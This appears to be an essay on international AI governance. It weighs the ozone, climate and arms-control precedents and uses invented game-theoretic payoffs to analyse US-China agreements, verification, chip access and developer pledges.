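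Having few decisive states also has a disadvantage. Snidal found that concern about relative gains matters most between two states, and AI is close to that case. Ho and co-authors, including Snidal, expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", though they think the major powers could share an interest in safety.

### The cost of holding back

An AI developer, like the United States on ozone, may gain enough from some precautions to take them even if others don't. It has much less reason to prevent harms that fall on other people, such as a pandemic that its model helped someone start.

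According to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, safety measures for AI would cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. This is plausible for testing and security, but a limit on the models themselves would also delay their benefits. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year. Delaying all of that by one year would cost about as much as the whole energy transition might. A narrower limit would cost less. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt dangerous advances but let people go on using today's safe systems. (Superintelligence means AI that is far better than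 people at almost everything.)

Chemical companies stopped resisting the ozone treaty once they had substitutes to sell. Solar power is now often cheaper than coal, so even countries that care little about the climate have a reason to build it. *To Address AI Risks* doubts that safe AI will ever have a similar commercial advantage over unsafe AI. That may be too pessimistic about reliability, because customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they have less reason to pay for protecting strangers from harm.

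### Checking on a rival

Scientists can detect violations of the ozone treaty from far away. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. An AI agreement would need another way to detect violations, because air samples cannot show what a data centre is training.

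In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also see military and commercial secrets. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests that the United States and China track each other's use of computing power instead. Such tracking should work better for large training runs than for improvements in algorithms, which need no new buildings.

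Inspectors would also have little time to detect secret training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and reports that the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months. The Montreal Protocol took effect 15 months after governments agreed to it, and the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. A year of secret AI training could change which country leads, while a year of secret CFC production does only a little damage to the ozone layer.

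### The formula applied to the three problems

Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), shows how these differences might affect a state's decision. V is what the state gains from an agreement, W is what its rival gains, and k is how much the state cares about the difference. The payoffs here are invented.

For ozone, suppose the United States gains 20 and its rival, which has longer to comply, gains 21. In the earlier ten-state climate example, the state gains 4 and its exempt rival gains 10. If cuts are expensive, the state loses 3 instead of gaining 4.

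Suppose an AI race carries some chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100, and an agreement to slow down removes that chance. By slowing down, the leading state loses 6 in delayed benefits and lost business, while its rival loses only 2 because it had less business to lose. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, removing it is worth 10 to each state, so the leader has a net gain of 4 and the rival has a net gain of 8.

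| | V | W | U if k = 0 | U if k = 0.5 | U if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 20 | 21 | 20 | 19.5 | 18 |
| Climate, cheap cuts | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 | −8 |
| Climate, expensive cuts | −3 | 10 | −3 | −9.5 | −29 |
| AI, 1% chance of catastrophe | −5 | −1 | −5 | −7 | −13 |
| AI, 10% chance | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| AI, 20% chance | 14 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 6 |

The state signs if U is above zero. It would sign the ozone treaty unless k exceeded 20, and it would refuse expensive climate cuts even if it ignored its rival. Its decision on AI depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how much it values being ahead. Both states would suffer the catastrophe, so a higher chance of it raises V and W equally and leaves the gap at 4. A leader that doesn't care about the gap signs if it puts the chance above 6%. This threshold rises to 14% with k = 2 and 46% with k = 10.

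The rival would calculate differently. At a 1% chance, it loses 1 by slowing down but the leader loses 5, so a rival with k = 0.5 values the agreement at 1. It signs to hold the leader back, even though it sees little danger. If the agreement instead froze the leader's advantage permanently, the rival would have a reason to refuse.

### How much is a lead worth?

Being ahead in AI matters more to a government if it thinks the leader could disarm or dominate everyone else. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, would give a country that power. An attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, without being able to rehearse, while the rival used decoys and moved its missiles. If Fearon is right, Powell's work suggests that k should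 be fairly low, since states can cooperate for absolute gains when war would be too destructive.

But governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Under the payoffs in the table, a leader that refuses the agreement at a 10% risk must have a k of at least 1.

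Safety work can raise the same worry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that joint safety research may also make a rival's systems more capable. The climate talks had no close equivalent, although clean technology does help the recipient's industries.

### Would the two states keep their promises?

A state may prefer an agreement to a race and still do better by breaking the agreement. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country speeds up, both lose c because of the added danger.

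Suppose being first is worth 100 to a country (A), being second is worth 40 (B), and speeding up alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each can expect 70. A country that speeds up alone can expect 82 minus c, where c is the loss both suffer from the added danger if either speeds up. If c is less than 12, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, speeding up alone yields only 62, so neither wants to start. But once one country has sped up, both lose the 20 anyway, and the other can raise its payoff from 38 to 50 by following. Like countries deciding whether to join the Montreal Protocol, each should cooperate only if it expects the other to. This is why Abraham and colleagues think verification is necessary even when the danger outweighs the prize.

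The second country follows partly because the model assumes that its own haste adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the result. They also find that, in a version where countries choose repeatedly, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development is profitable until it does.

In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher compares winning the race with nobody building superintelligence. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of it makes building pointless while the rival holds back, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 exactly offsets a 10% chance of losing 9. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The calculation leaves out the harm of losing the race, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. A reader objected that a leader who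 hoped AI would greatly extend their own life might value winning much more. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also think the race is a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and C measures how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

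- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If winning brings 70% of that advantage, the limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A large lead creates a different problem, because the leader may pause while the other state races. This happens when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7 if the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both race.

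These limits are low for something that could kill everyone, which might make a pause easy, but they depend on governments accepting the 15% figure. If officials thought racing carried a 1% risk for the same gain in speed, the limit of 1.6 would rise to about 38. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing polls, open letters, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the summit at Bletchley Park that year. Public alarm may be growing, but Trump has since revoked the order, and his administration has opposed international control of AI.

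### Writers who choose ozone

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) uses the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent for national moratoria on advanced AI that would grow into a treaty. The ozone history partly supports this, since the United States banned most CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol. But CFC producers could switch to other chemicals, whereas a moratorium on the most capable AI leaves its developers with no equivalent product.

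Another supporter of a treaty, speaking in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, lists Montreal alongside the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The speaker claims only that governments have done similar things "to some extent", and warns against treating a ban on superintelligence as normal diplomacy. This is a fair use of the precedent, because Montreal shows that nearly every government can agree to end production of a profitable product, but not that they would do so for every product.

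*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to three conditions: scientists agreed on the danger, companies had alternatives, and poorer countries received money and technology. Rich countries could certainly pay poorer ones under an AI agreement, but AI researchers do not agree on how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody has an equally capable safe alternative. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that people could easily understand the danger of skin cancer. Hacking by AI systems may be just as easy to understand, but a loss of control over superintelligence is harder to picture.

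The disagreement also appears in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, which began when Tom Dlal praised the protocol on its anniversary. One reply called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few factories and simple substitutes. Another answered that AI is concentrated too, and that governments could pause the leading developers for a while without much difficulty. Both replies have a point, because concentration makes a pause easier to carry out but doesn't make governments want one.

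### Writers who choose climate

*To Address AI Risks* considers climate change a closer parallel because increasingly capable AI, like greenhouse gases, is a single cause of many different harms. It recommends patiently building organisations, persuading the public and winning small victories until better technology makes stricter rules affordable. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now, so governments could hardly have required them then. This advice is weaker for AI, which may become dangerous long before safety research has had 50 years to mature. The essay accepts that AI will probably move faster, and that nuclear non-proliferation may be a better model where the safe technology isn't the cheaper one.

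*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that writing off a rival early can be a serious mistake. Many climate campaigners dismissed China as an obstacle, yet it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. This is good advice, but China had a commercial reason to build solar panels and would need some other reason to limit its best AI models.

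The same essay questions the Chatham House researchers' hope that a crisis would produce an agreement. Hurricanes, floods and heatwaves have not led to climate policies in proportion to the danger. The essay argues that reform also needs ready-made ideas and a popular movement, and that AI reform has the ideas but not yet the movement.

### Writers who treat AI as a security matter

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks for lessons in international security agreements instead of environmental ones. There is a good case for this, because arms negotiations often involve two rivals who distrust each other, and they have still produced agreements. Brundage and Werner cite the Soviet Union and the United States, which agreed to limits and set up hotlines while competing in nuclear weapons and nuclear power. They think the United States and China share an interest in human survival but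 have diverging interests over relative gains and the distribution of power.

Nuclear agreements are not a close match either. Governments can permit power stations and prohibit bombs because inspectors can tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe think traditional arms control is unsuited to AI because military and civilian AI are hard to distinguish. They propose making military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks, so that governments have something to inspect. This might help with weapons, but it would not address a civilian model that escaped control.

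*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) puts AI orders of magnitude above both climate change and nuclear weapons on an index of how hard it is for states to coordinate. The ranking depends on the scores Dasdan assigns to each problem, so the exact ratio means little. As evidence, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But countries already at war have much less reason to accept limits than countries trying to avoid war.

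The United States and China have reached one small agreement on AI. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts that in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted, so the agreement is little evidence of whether they would accept a limit that required a sacrifice.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) examines bodies that govern aviation, nuclear energy, finance and climate science. It concludes that the functions AI needs, such as setting standards or building scientific agreement, matter more than which institution AI most resembles. This approach makes it possible to borrow from several institutions at once, but it doesn't settle how to persuade a reluctant power to join, which was the hardest part of the climate talks.

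### Staged duties

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries was safe because using more CFCs gave them no power over other countries. An AI agreement could also give some countries more time to comply, but only if they could not take the lead while they waited. China is too close to the lead for this, because if it is seven months behind, even a one-year delay could put it ahead. Countries much further behind, such as Brazil, could have several years as long as they accepted a ceiling from the start. This would ease the concern, reported in Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, that limits on AI could stop less developed countries from catching up.

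Governments could also relax the limits for everyone in stages. Finke recommends keeping them for a fixed period while a new organisation works out when development would be safe. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest data centre took about that long to build, so the others would have some chance to respond if an outsider began to catch up. AI developers want to continue, so the conditions for lifting the limits could be as hard to negotiate as the limits themselves. Climate negotiators never had to plan for lifting limits, since nobody wants to bring the emissions back.

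### Access to chips and markets

Trade measures might transfer better to AI. The economist William Nordhaus suggested that members of a climate agreement give one another trade benefits that outsiders could not have. *Earth stewardship* compares this idea with the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that could exclude those who ignored its standards from valuable markets. Ho and colleagues think access to the most advanced AI could itself be a reason to join. The treaty proposed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) includes sanctions and, if those fail, limited cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Threatening a nuclear power with such attacks would be extremely dangerous, and the threat would be hard to believe.

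All these measures require members to control something that outsiders need and cannot soon replace. Advanced chips meet this condition for most countries, although companies can rent them abroad or smuggle them. The United States already restricts China's supply, so threatening to withhold chips would put much less pressure on China. Members would probably have to offer China more chips as a reward for joining.

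That reward could lead the United States to reject the agreement. In the invented example with a 10% risk, the leader gains 4 and the rival 8. If the rival also receives chips worth 3 to it, its gain rises to 11 and the gap grows from 4 to 7. The leader then refuses at any k above 0.57, compared with 1 before. The offer might still work if inspectors could confirm that the chips were being used for permitted work, but that again depends on verification. The United States would also have to want an agreement. Other countries could hardly use chips to punish an American refusal, because American companies design most of them.

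### Self-set pledges

Harvard International Review says many countries joined the Paris Agreement because they could set their own targets. AI companies already do something similar when they publish their own safety policies. These pledges are easy to obtain because a company can write one it expects to meet and change it later.

Pledges need to be specific enough for outsiders to compare, and someone has to check them. They also work best when each participant's restraint helps regardless of what the others do. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway doesn't emit helps even if other countries miss their targets, as long as Norway's restraint doesn't lead them to emit more.

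Suppose ten AI developers each have an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 1.9%, so voluntary pledges achieve a lot even though one developer ignores them. But if the tenth rushes to take the lead and its risk rises to 10%, the total becomes 10.8%, which is higher than before anyone made a pledge.
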